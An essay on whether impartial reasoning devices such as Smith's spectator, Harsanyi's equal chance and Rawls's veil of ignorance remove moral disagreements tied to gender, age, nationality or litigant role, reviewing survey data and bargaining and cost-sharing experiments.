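# Do moral views tied to social position disappear under impartial reflection?

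## Social position, moral views and ways of reasoning impartially

Moral views vary with social position. Women and men often give different answers on average to questions about fairness, harm and sharing, and so do the old and the young, the rich and the poor, and people from different countries. Philosophers have suspected since the eighteenth century that partiality explains part of this disagreement, and they have proposed ways of reasoning that would set aside a person's own position. Economists and psychologists have since tried versions of these methods on people, which makes it possible to ask how much of the disagreement disappears.

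*Moral Decision Making* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the only passenger in a self-driving car about to hit ten pedestrians. The car could stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill the passenger. Participants rated the car that swerves as the more moral design but wanted to buy the one that protects its passenger. Pedestrians have the opposite interest, so a dispute between riders and pedestrians over what carmakers should build is partly about who gets killed. The question is whether they would still disagree if neither knew, or cared, which group they belonged to.

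When Martin and colleagues gave participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, the gap between what participants called moral and what they would buy disappeared, and they became more willing to buy the car that swerves. But people switch between riding and walking several times a day, which they can't do with age or nationality, so views that developed with those may be harder to change.

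Here, a moral view is position-dependent if it is more common in some social positions than in others. A belief about the duties of a particular role need not be position-dependent. A mother owes her own child more than she owes the neighbour's child, and childless people can accept that as readily as parents do. The belief would be position-dependent if parents mostly held it and childless people mostly denied it. Whether duties tied to roles count against impartial reasoning is a separate dispute.

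### Four ways position gets into a judgment

A restaurant owner and a waiter might disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would be fair. Their social positions could have influenced their judgments in at least four ways, and someone who hears only their conclusions cannot tell which.

The most obvious way social position can affect moral views is through what the person judging stands to gain or lose. If a waiter's wage rises, the restaurant owner pays more and the waiter earns more. Both can be sincere when they disagree about whether the raise is fair, because people tend to judge as fair whatever benefits them and usually don't notice they are doing it. Psychologists call this self-serving bias.

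The two may also believe different things about the world. The owner has watched competitors close when costs rose, and the waiter has watched colleagues fall behind on the rent. Each generalizes from a real but unrepresentative sample. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) doubted that any theory of justice could avoid this problem. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, he suggested that people with different life experiences may never have the same information, and that it may then be impossible to find principles that everyone could accept.

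People also pick up values from family, religion or country. If the owner grew up hearing that people are entitled to what they produce, and the waiter grew up hearing that nobody who works full time should be poor, they may still disagree when they agree on every fact and neither has money at stake. Such principles can feel too obvious to need defending. Arrow recalled how hard it was to persuade his economics students that a producer's right to what they produce was not self-evident.

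Traits such as risk aversion and confidence are less visible. An owner who put her savings into a restaurant is probably more comfortable with risk than most people, and may therefore value safety nets less. The causation can run either way. Bold people may be more likely to become owners, and in standard economic theory wealth itself influences attitudes to risk, as Philippe Mongin notes (Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*).

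Hiding people's identities from them deals with personal stake, because two people who don't know which of them will pay and which will be paid cannot tilt the rule in their own favour. It doesn't change their factual beliefs, since a person who doesn't know whether she will be the owner still remembers the restaurants that closed. Sharing evidence might help with differences in belief, but that is a separate treatment. People also keep their values, unless they somehow set them aside along with their identities. Personal traits can matter more than before, because people now face a gamble on their own place instead of a question about fairness. Where place depends on performance, confidence matters too, because a person who feels sure of finishing near the top again has a stake, based on her guess about where she will finish.

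### Smith's spectator

The oldest of the three main devices, from Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), involves no ignorance. Smith started from a comparison with eyesight. From where he sat writing, an immense landscape seemed only as big as the small window it filled, and he could compare the landscape with the room only by imagining himself equally far from both. He thought that interests work the same way. In his example, a European would lie awake if he were about to lose his little finger but would sleep soundly after the destruction of China, provided he never saw the victims.

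To correct for this, a person has to look at a conflict "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either party. When he judges his own conduct, he divides himself into a judge and a person judged, and he approves of what he did only if the judge can sympathize with his motives.

Adam Smith described an impartial, well-informed judge who knows who everybody is and what each of them would lose, but has no stake in the outcome. Experimenters copy this arrangement when they ask people to divide money between two strangers, and they use Smith's term "impartial spectator" for anyone who decides between other people with nothing to gain from the result. This approach has an advantage over later devices for impartial reasoning because the spectator's own income isn't at risk, so fear for her own fate cannot influence the decision.

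The impartial spectator still keeps her facts and values, and in Smith's account she could hardly do otherwise. He thought that a person who grew up alone could not judge his own character or the beauty of his own face, because society provides the mirror for both. Two people who learned to judge in different societies may therefore imagine rather different spectators. Smith also conceded that this inner judge wavers when everyone else loudly disagrees.

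### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi turned impartiality into a problem about risk. A chooser compares two ways of arranging a society of n people. She knows how each person would fare under both, but not which of them she will be, and she gives every place the same probability, 1/n. If she turns out to be person i she will have i's tastes as well as i's income, so the number that counts is u_i, the utility of the arrangement to i (a number that represents how far i prefers it to others). The standard theory of rational choice under risk tells her to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Her ranking of arrangements is therefore

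W = (1/n) Σ u_i

which is average utility. With a fixed population, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total, so a chooser who starts out merely not knowing who she is ends up a utilitarian.

The observer has to take on people's tastes as well as their positions. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an example in which Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. To assess an arrangement that gives each of them their favourite, the observer considers a 50% chance of getting the apple as Ann, with Ann's tastes, and a 50% chance of getting the strawberry as Bob, with Bob's tastes. William Vickrey sketched a similar argument in 1945, but his chooser keeps her own preferences and is ignorant only of her place in the income distribution. Mongin thinks Vickrey's version therefore has no ethical significance, since an impartial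 judge ought to give her own tastes no more weight than anyone else's. Experimenters can nevertheless run only Vickrey's version, because participants who agree not to know their income still know what they like.

Harsanyi's version is also incomplete. The formula gives all choosers the same ranking only if they agree on how to compare whole lives, for example on whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poor with cheap ones. Mongin points out that two people can understand both lives perfectly and still prefer different ones. In his adaptation of a La Fontaine fable, the banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Without the assumption of agreement, each observer still arrives at an average of everyone's utilities, but she uses her own scales to add them up. Impartiality doesn't settle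 whose scales are right. It doesn't establish the equal odds either, because someone can be ignorant of her place without believing that all places are equally likely.

### Rawls's thicker veil

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society together behind a "veil of ignorance", a name writers now use for any device in which people choose without knowing which of the affected positions will be theirs. Rawls's choosers don't know their class, social status, intelligence or strength. They also don't know their psychological peculiarities or their conception of the good, meaning their own view of what makes a life worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they don't know their attitudes towards risk or the history and wealth of their society either. They keep a general knowledge of economics,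 psychology and the other sciences, and they know that they will need rights, opportunities, income and self-respect to pursue whatever they turn out to want.

Harsanyi's observer takes people's desires as she finds them, so if a segregated society has taught its members racial prejudice, that prejudice is counted along with their other desires. Rawls wanted principles by which such desires could be judged, so he kept his choosers from knowing about them. He also withheld probabilities, and the philosopher Ben Davies gives an example of why (Davies, in *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*). Someone who knew that 90% of the population was Catholic could rationally rig the rules in favour of Catholics and accept the small risk of not being one.

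Without probabilities the choosers have no average to compute. Rawls argued that they would look at the worst place in each society and pick the society in which the worst place is best, a rule known as maximin. He did not think the rule sensible in general, but he thought it made sense when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about what she might gain above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives whose worst outcomes she could not accept. He thought these conditions held when choosing the rules of a whole society, a choice that is made once and in which she could lose freedom of conscience. His choosers settle first on equal basic liberties for everyone, then on fair access to positions and on allowing inequalities of wealth and authority only where these benefit the worst-off.

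Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that this attempt to replace utilitarianism fails. He thought rational people in Rawls's situation would assume they were equally likely to occupy any social position and choose the highest average utility. Arrow described concern with the worst possible outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion. He objected that maximin apparently requires a medical procedure that keeps some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if its cost reduces everyone else to poverty. Rawls answered that such cases would not arise in practice. He also denied that his choosers are timid by temperament, since he thought even a keen gambler should refuse to bet her basic liberties. In later work he relied mainly on the claim that some outcomes are unacceptable, and little on the choosers' lack of probabilities. That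 is probably the better defence, but it applies only to choices in which one of the options is unacceptable, and many real disputes about taxes or pensions are not like that.

Rawls rules out all four routes to disagreement by stipulating that the choosers behind his veil have the same information and the same motives. He says that anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning within its limits on information. But real people who try this bring their own beliefs, values and attitudes to risk, so only observation can show how much they still disagree.

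### Two societies

A small example shows why some moral views tied to social position might disappear under impartial reflection. Three people will live either in society A, with incomes of 10, 50 and 90, or in society B, with incomes of 30, 45 and 60. If they know their places and each cares only about their own income, A wins by two votes to one, because the richest person gets 30 more there and the middle person 5 more, while the poorest gets 20 less. In a second version, nobody knows their place, and each person has an equal chance of all three.

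A risk-neutral chooser values every extra unit of income equally, so she compares the mean incomes, 50 for A and 45 for B, and chooses A. A chooser with logarithmic utility values equal proportional gains equally, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much to her as going from 45 to 90. She compares certainty equivalents, the sure incomes she would find exactly as good as each gamble. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the cube root of the product of the three incomes, which is about 36 for A and 43 for B, so she chooses B.

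| Chooser | Figure compared | Society A | Society B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Mean income | 50 | 45 | A |
| Square-root utility | Certainty equivalent | 43.2 | 44.1 | B |
| Logarithmic utility | Certainty equivalent | 35.6 | 43.3 | B |
| Maximin | Lowest income | 10 | 30 | B |

Mild risk aversion is enough to make B the better choice. Square-root utility, which is less risk-averse than logarithmic utility, narrowly favours B.

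The risk-neutral and logarithmic choosers in the table both reasoned impartially, since each gave every place the same weight and neither knew where she would land. They disagree because the logarithmic chooser minds a bad outcome more. If one social group contains more cautious people than another, the two groups will still differ over A and B after everyone has reasoned impartially. Hiding people's places could even create a disagreement between groups that agreed when they knew their places.

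Attitudes to risk don't affect every choice behind a veil of ignorance. When only two outcomes are possible, such as living and dying, expected utility theory tells anyone who prefers to live to take the option with the better odds, however cautious or reckless she is. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course. Martin and colleagues object that swerving was the risk-averse option. This objection is weakened by the fact that a risk-seeking participant should have chosen swerving too. Their other objection is stronger. A participant in Huang's version could choose swerving purely to improve her own chance of surviving, and the instructions told her to think of herself. In Martin's version, participants had even odds of being passenger or pedestrian, so self-interest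 favoured neither option and they could decide based on the number of deaths.

### Measuring how much disagreement goes away

Comparing cases as different as car design and income distribution takes a common measure. The gap is the difference between two groups' average judgments on the same question. Researchers can measure it once among people who know their role, and again among people who don't or who judge as spectators. Then

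share of the gap removed = 1 − (gap with role hidden / gap with role known)

Suppose that 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners prefer society A when they know their incomes, and that the figures are 60% and 50% when they don't. The gap between the groups falls from 50 points to a residual gap of 10, so the share removed is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8.

The share of the gap removed by hiding roles is negative when hiding them widens the gap, and undefined when there was no gap to start with. If the starting gap is small, chance variation in the sample can give the share almost any value. The share is also the same whether both groups move towards the middle or one group fully adopts the other's view. A question so confusing that people answer at random would shrink the gap too, but that would not be impartial agreement. The share also reflects only the net effect of hiding roles. Hiding them may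 remove a large effect of personal stake but introduce a smaller effect of risk aversion, in which case the share understates how much of the original gap was due to self-interest.

On this measure, the strong claim is that impartial reasoning eliminates gaps, so the share removed is 1, and the weak claim is that it shrinks them, so the share is above 0. A single well-measured remaining gap refutes the strong claim as a general thesis, but failing to detect one in a small sample does little to establish it. The two societies already give some reason to doubt the strong claim, at least for devices that hide people's places but leave them their own attitudes to risk. The weak claim is easier to satisfy but can still be false. For example, Hindus and Muslims differ over eating beef and pork, and since neither side holds its view for material gain, hiding who gains would probably leave that gap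 about the same.

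## How far moral values differ by gender and age across countries

A veil of ignorance could remove only as much moral disagreement as already exists, and women and men usually disagree little. Researchers express such gaps as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If women average 3.2 on some scale, men average 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.2.

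### Women and men

*Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) analysed the largest sample on moral values, 336,691 people who answered a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. The theory divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Women scored higher on care, fairness and purity, and the sexes hardly differed on loyalty and authority. About three quarters of the participants were American volunteers who had found the questionnaire online. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) lists the gap between women and men in care as 0.45 for this sample and 0.27 for a second sample of 11,969 people in 19 countries. The table doesn't name the unit, but it is probably standard deviations.

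Schwartz and Rubel (2005), in *Sex differences in value priorities*, combined 127 samples from 70 countries, in which 77,528 people rated how important ten values were as guiding principles in their lives. Men gave more weight than women to power, achievement, pleasure, stimulation and self-direction, and less to benevolence (concern for the people close to them) and universalism (concern for everyone). The median gap was 0.15, and the largest, for power, was 0.32.

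Neither of these projects had representative samples throughout, but Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, did, with 80,000 people in 76 countries. Their survey combined self-descriptions with choices about money. To measure risk-taking, for example, interviewers offered five successive choices between a fixed payment and a lottery, adjusting the offer each time to find the point at which the person valued both equally. Women were 0.11 standard deviations more altruistic than men and 0.17 standard deviations less willing to take risks, adjusting for age, education, income, self-rated maths skills and country.

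Altruism and risk-taking affect what people think a society should do for its poorest members, but they are not moral views. Interviewers for the European Social Survey ask about such views more directly. Every two years since 2002, they have asked people whether the government should reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In *What Drives Gender Gaps in Preferences for Redistribution?*, Bozzano and Scabrosetti (2025) pooled the answers of 299,653 people in 39 countries. Women averaged 3.94 and men about 3.8, so d is about 0.14.

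The table converts these gaps into two more intuitive figures. Overlap is the area shared by two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. It equals 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives Φ(d/√2), the chance that a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring sex outscores a randomly chosen member of the other.

| Survey | Measure | Higher | d | Overlap | Chance of outscoring |
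|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Hermle | Altruism | Women | 0.11 | 96% | 53% |
| Bozzano and Scabrosetti | Support for redistribution | Women | 0.14 | 94% | 54% |
| Schwartz and Rubel | Median of ten values | Varies | 0.15 | 94% | 54% |
| Falk and Hermle | Risk-taking | Men | 0.17 | 93% | 55% |
| Schwartz and Rubel | Power | Men | 0.32 | 87% | 59% |
| Atari and colleagues | Care | Women | 0.45 | 82% | 62% |

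Someone shown one woman's and one man's answer about redistribution would guess correctly which was whose about 54% of the time. Bell curves only approximate the scores, especially for care, where many people score near the maximum. A small difference in averages also produces a larger imbalance between men and women at the extremes. With a gap of 0.32 standard deviations, there are almost two men for every woman among people who score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint of the two averages.

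Whether men and women differ on a value can depend on the questionnaire. Zakharin and Bates gave a newer version to 1,659 people in Britain and 830 in the United States, who rated how well 36 statements described them. Women again scored higher on care, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the earlier gap in purity disappeared. The older version included items about disgust, and women tend to be more easily disgusted, so that gap may have had little to do with morality. This explanation is uncertain, because a 2023 study using the newer version still found a small gap in purity and almost none in care.

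The newer questionnaire also divides fairness into equality, the view that people should have similar outcomes, and proportionality, the view that rewards should match effort or contribution. Women scored higher on equality and men on proportionality. Averaging the two into a single fairness score would have hidden the part of this disagreement that matters most for arguments about taxes.

Gaps this small make it hard to show that impartial reasoning removes them. Suppose d is 0.15 when people know their roles and zero when they don't. An experimenter would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups (women and men, with roles known and hidden), or 5,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Experimenters would do better to start with questions that show larger gaps.

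### Young and old

Age gaps can be larger. Zakharin and Bates combined loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality into one "binding" score, and estimated that an 80-year-old scores 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 70%. The estimate extends a straight line to ages that were probably rare in their online samples, where the average age was about 40. It also averages the United States and Britain, although the relationship with age was nearly twice as strong in the United States.

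Care did not change with age in either country, and support for equality fell. Yet in Europe, support for redistribution rises with age. *Preferences for Redistribution* (Bozzano and Scabrosetti, 2024) found it lowest among people aged 25 or younger and highest among those over 65. The correlation was only 0.075. If the relationship is a straight line, support rises by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale between ages 20 and 80.

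These findings are compatible. A pensioner can want the state to narrow income differences without thinking that people should end up with similar amounts, and she may gain from the policy herself. But the findings make it hard to say that people become more or less egalitarian with age. Bozzano and Scabrosetti list earlier studies that also disagree, with support for redistribution rising with age in some, falling in others and peaking in middle age in the rest.

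There is also a problem that no sample size can fix. In any one survey, everyone who is 70 was born about fifty years before everyone who is 20. The older group may think differently because people change as they age, or because people born in those years grew up with different values and kept them. A simple model shows why repeating the survey doesn't fully help:

support = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

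Birth year is survey year minus age, so the model reduces to

support = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × survey year

A single survey shows only a − c, the combined effect of ageing and birth year. Repeated surveys add p + c, which gives two known quantities for three unknowns. The European slope is about 0.004 points per year of age. Ageing could produce all of it, but the data would look the same if nobody changed with age, each later birth year lowered support by 0.004 points, and each calendar year raised everyone's support by 0.004. Following the same individuals for decades doesn't solve this, because a person's age still equals the survey year minus their birth year. Researchers need a further assumption, such as that ageing works through events like retirement that they can measure separately.

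Repeated surveys can still rule out some explanations. Bozzano and Scabrosetti found that men aged 25 or younger supported redistribution less in the latest round than men of that age did in 2002, while young women's support hardly changed. Ageing can't explain a difference between people of the same age, so either young men now grow up with different values or something since 2002 has affected them in particular.

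Why young and old people hold different values matters for impartial reasoning. If views change with age, most young people will eventually hold the views of the old, so a person who thinks about her whole life already has some reason to weigh both. If views come from the period in which people grew up, a 20-year-old will never come to hold the views of today's older people, and hiding her age from her would not change her values.

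### Differences between countries

Nationality usually predicts values better than gender or age does. Schwartz and Rubel found that sex typically explained less of the variation in values than age, and much less than culture. The European data on redistribution allow a rough comparison. Individual support correlates at 0.07 with being a woman, 0.08 with age and −0.17 with the average income of the person's country. Squaring these correlations shows that gender accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in support, age for 0.6% and national income for 3%. Other differences between countries would add to the 3%. Household income accounts for about 4%.

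People in different countries also judge specific cases differently. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people when it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save several. Approval varied substantially between countries and was lower where people find it hard to replace friends and partners. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone may signal that a person is a reliable companion, which would make part of the country gap a response to local circumstances.

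People can agree much more widely on the underlying moral distinctions than on the verdicts. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, gave similar dilemmas to 659 people in Russia and in three English-speaking countries. Men and women in both samples thought it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, and worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

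Differences between countries are harder to interpret than differences between men and women. A Russian and a Canadian answer in different languages and may use a rating scale differently, while men and women in the same country at least read the same words.

### Do gaps shrink where women and men are more equal?

If women and men hold different values because they occupy unequal positions, the gap should be smaller where their positions are more equal. Falk and Hermle call this the social role hypothesis. They tested it against the resource hypothesis, that people can develop and express distinct preferences only once they have enough money and freedom. Under that hypothesis, gaps should grow with wealth and equality.

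Across their 76 countries, the gaps between men and women were larger where gender equality and GDP per person were higher. The gap in altruism correlated at 0.51 with an index of gender equality and at 0.58 with the logarithm of GDP per person. A combined index of all six measured gaps correlated at 0.56 with equality and 0.67 with GDP, and each relationship held after adjusting for the other. Atari and colleagues likewise found larger moral gaps in Western, individualist and gender-equal societies. In *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (2023), Herlitz and colleagues reviewed 54 articles on psychological sex differences. They found that more of these differences were larger under better living conditions than were smaller, although gaps in mathematics, sexual behaviour and partner preferences were smaller.

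The European data on redistribution fit the same pattern. Bozzano and Scabrosetti found that women favour redistribution more than men do by a margin that widens as gender equality rises, and that in the least equal countries men favour it slightly more. This reversal deserves little weight because very few observations lie in the range where it occurs, which is below about 0.6 on an equality index with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

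Critics accept that the correlations exist but dispute what they mean. The countries with the most gender equality are mostly Western, so anything else that is more common in the West will also correlate with large gender gaps. Berggren and Bergh (2025), in *Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox*, reanalysed several of the major studies and found this pattern. Gabrielle Sorensen, in Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't*, reports that cold weather predicted gender gaps about as well as equality did. When Berggren and Bergh compared countries only within seven cultural groups, so Sweden was compared with Norway but not Iran, the relationship lost statistical significance in six data sets and reversed in one.

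They also suspect that the questionnaires work less well in some countries than in others. Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) gives the example of "I tend to vote for liberal politicians", a statement that may distinguish between personalities in Sweden but not in a country with limited voting rights. Items that work badly add noise, which shrinks d. In the simplest case, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, the share of variation in scores that isn't noise. If the true gap is 0.30 everywhere, it will look like 0.27 where reliability is 0.8 and 0.19 where it is 0.4. Sorensen reports that adjusting for data quality alone weakened the link between equality and gender gaps by 80% on average.

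Ville-Juhani Ilmarinen and Jan-Erik Lönnqvist raised a different objection, which the University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox* describes. They reanalysed 15 variables, including altruism and trust, by looking at men's and women's averages separately. Men and women did not move in opposite directions on any of the variables as equality increased, although a widening gap can suggest that they do. For example, both sexes want less redistribution in more equal European countries, and the gap widens because women's support falls more slowly. According to Sorensen, Ilmarinen and Lönnqvist also found that the usual way of standardizing the gaps had exaggerated their relationship with equality by about 60%.

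Some of the original findings withstand these criticisms better than others. Falk and Hermle had checked whether people's use of rating scales could explain their result, and found that gaps in monetary choices correlated with equality as strongly as gaps in self-descriptions (0.48 for both). Cerioli and Formozov reproduced the main results in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences in Economic Preferences*, but questioned several choices of method. Atari and colleagues had already adjusted for culturally similar countries not being independent observations, and their pattern remained. The reanalyses show that comparing countries at one moment is a poor way to find out what equality does, but they don't show that gender gaps are the same size everywhere.

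Tracking the same countries over time is better than comparing different ones, because it rules out lasting differences between countries as an explanation. Fors Connolly, Goossen and Hjerm did this in 2020 with data on basic values from 235,339 people in 32 European countries. They also found larger gaps in the more equal countries, but men's and women's values converged over the years. According to Sorensen, rising equality is either unrelated to the gaps or associated with smaller ones. But the unadjusted gap in views on redistribution stayed roughly constant over two decades, and young women and men have recently moved apart.

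An equality index is also an imperfect measure of how equal women's and men's social positions are. Falk and Hermle's index combines two international indices with women's share in the labour force and the years since women won the vote. A country can score well on all of these while women still take most of the career breaks, work more of the part-time jobs and retire on smaller pensions. Women there would still have more reason than men to want a safety net. So even if the paradox were firmly established, it would not prove that the remaining differences are innate. The convergence over time gives some support to the view that position matters, at least for general values.

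### Adjusting for income is not the same as ignoring it

Bozzano and Scabrosetti used statistical adjustment to calculate how much of the gender gap in support for redistribution each of several factors could account for. Income could account for some of it, since the women in their sample lived in poorer households on average. Political ideology and egalitarian beliefs could also account for some, but most of the gap remained unexplained.

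The gap that remains after such an adjustment differs from the one impartial reasoning would leave. A man and a woman with the same income today may expect different incomes in ten years, and each still answers with their own future in mind. Adjusting for egalitarian beliefs has the opposite problem, because it removes a moral disagreement that might well survive behind a veil of ignorance.

In the European survey, widowed women support redistribution more strongly than any other marital group. Their answers don't show whether this comes from personal stake, experience, upbringing or a dislike of risk. The interviewers didn't ask them to imagine that they might turn out to be someone else, as economists do in laboratory votes on tax rates, or to divide money between strangers, as researchers did in an experiment covering 60 countries.

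## Fairness with the role known and hidden: a lawsuit and a climate agreement

Experimenters can isolate the effect of personal stake on people's views by assigning positions at random, which surveys can't do. If coin tosses decide which students play the plaintiff in a lawsuit and which play the defendant, the two groups will on average have the same values, experience and temperament. Any difference between the groups' views of a fair settlement that is larger than chance would produce must then come from the roles.

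### One accident, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, did this with a real case from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The two participants in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew they had done so. Each participant wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a judge who read the file had awarded, earning $1 if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of simultaneous bids.

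*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) sets out the payments, which made disagreement expensive. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for each round without agreement, up to $25,000, and if they never agreed they had to accept the judge's figure of $30,560. If a pair settled on that figure in the first round, the defendant would leave with $6.94 and the plaintiff with $3.06, compared with $4.44 and $0.56 if they never settled.

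The experimenters varied when people learned their role. Some participants knew from the start which side they were on. The others read the file and wrote down both figures first, and learned their role just before the bargaining. They judged fairness behind a veil of ignorance, so future plaintiffs and future defendants could differ only by chance.

The gap between plaintiffs and defendants is large when people know their role. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 26 pairs of business students who knew their roles throughout. Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award averaged $21,783 more than defendants', and 65% of the pairs settled. Judgments of fairness probably differ even more. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, note that in the first experiment with this kind of case, in 1993, roles influenced people's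 views of a fair settlement more than their guesses about the judge.

In the 1995 experiment, pairs who learned their roles only after reading the evidence settled more often, even though they had the same money at stake as everyone else when they bargained. If people simply claimed whatever suited them once there was something to claim, learning the role late would not have helped. This suggests that much of the bias forms before the bargaining, while people read the evidence and decide which parts matter. Autor explains that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

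Other evidence also suggests that the bias arises at the reading stage. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators in a simulated strike remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. After the lawsuit negotiation, participants rated the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment, biased weighing of the arguments accounted for the whole effect of learning the role early.

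In Hippel and Hoeppner's replication, early knowledge of roles again reduced settlements, but by much less than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success. The direction of the effect is believable, but timing probably matters less than the original experiment suggested.

A classroom experiment also complicates the explanation. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to argue for one side in a mock Supreme Court hearing and asked them who would win. More than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than 20% of those representing the respondent. Some students got their role five days before the hearing, when they hadn't started reading the law, and others got it 30 minutes before. The difference was larger in the second group. So people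 can also become biased after reading, perhaps by preparing to argue. In the lawsuit experiment, people who learned their role late had already committed themselves to a number, which may have protected them from this bias.

Disagreement of this kind can stop people from reaching a deal that would benefit both. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award P and the defendant expects D. Before the first bid, the plaintiff expects to end up with P − $25,000 if they never settle, and the defendant expects to lose D + $25,000. Any settlement between those two amounts is better for both, and such a settlement exists whenever P − D is less than $50,000. In the 1997 experiment, the guesses of the ten pairs who failed to settle were only $41,800 apart on average, so by their own expectations a typical pair could have gained by settling early. They may have held out because each thought the other's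 offers unfair.

### Dividing the cost of cutting emissions

Researchers can't randomly assign nationality, but they can disguise a problem so that people don't recognize their own country in it. In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) tried this with 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University. Each student divided a cost between a rich party whose income was growing slowly and a poorer one whose income was growing fast. They moved a slider, watched graphs of both parties' future incomes change, and stopped at the division they considered fairest.

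The researchers randomly gave each student one of three stories with the same numbers. In the first, the United States and China had to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In the second, "Country A" and "Country B" had to build a dam on a shared river to prevent floods. In the third, two farmers had to divert a stream.

| Parties | Americans: share for China or B | Chinese: share for China or B | Gap (points) | Share of gap removed | Agreement index |
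|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% | 15.4 | – | .54 |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% | 0.35 | 0.98 | .95 |
| Farmer A and Farmer B | 37.9% | 34.8% | 3.15 | 0.79 | .87 |

When the countries were named, the average Chinese and American answers differed by about 0.85 standard deviations, almost twice the largest gap between women and men in concern about care. Compared with the average American answer, the average Chinese answer would make annual GDP per person in 2040 about $12,200 lower in the United States and about $4,500 higher in China.

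Disguising the countries removed 98% of the gap. Americans put 7.8 points less on the poorer country than they had put on China, and Chinese students put 7.2 points more on it than they had put on China, so neither group simply adopted the other's view. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because if students had moved the slider at random, the averages would have been near 50% and the answers much more scattered.

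The farmers' story removed less of the gap, 79%, but the difference between the two versions could easily be chance. Given the standard errors that Kriss and colleagues report, the remaining gap could be as large as about 5 points with unnamed countries and 9 points with farmers. If we treat the original gap as exact, leaving the countries unnamed removed at least two thirds of it, and the farmers' story removed at least 40%.

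The agreement index measures how often a random American and a random Chinese student could agree without either giving way. They are compatible if the Chinese student would accept at least as large a share for China as the American asks. If both groups' answers have exactly the same distribution, that happens half the time, so the researchers divide the observed frequency by 0.5:

agreement index = P(Chinese answer ≥ American answer) / 0.5

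An index of .54 therefore means that 27% of pairs were compatible when the countries were named, compared with about 48% for the unnamed countries and about 44% for the farmers.

Kriss and colleagues' index doesn't support their suggestion that, without national bias, agreement "may occur with very high frequency". Even a perfect score of 1 would leave half of all random pairs incompatible, because it means only that Americans disagree with Chinese students as often as with one another. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, two random Americans judging the unnamed countries would differ by about 21 points on average, more than the original gap between the two nationalities. Nearly all of the disagreement within each group remained after disguising the countries had removed the disagreement between them.

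### Did culture play no part?

Kriss and colleagues conclude that self-serving bias caused the disagreement, rather than cultural differences in beliefs about fairness. But the disguise changed the problem as well as the names. A student might sincerely think that countries with a long history of emissions should pay more because they did more to cause climate change, whereas nobody caused the flood in the dam story. If Chinese students gave more weight to past emissions than Americans did, switching to a dam would have removed that disagreement even if national interest played no part in it.

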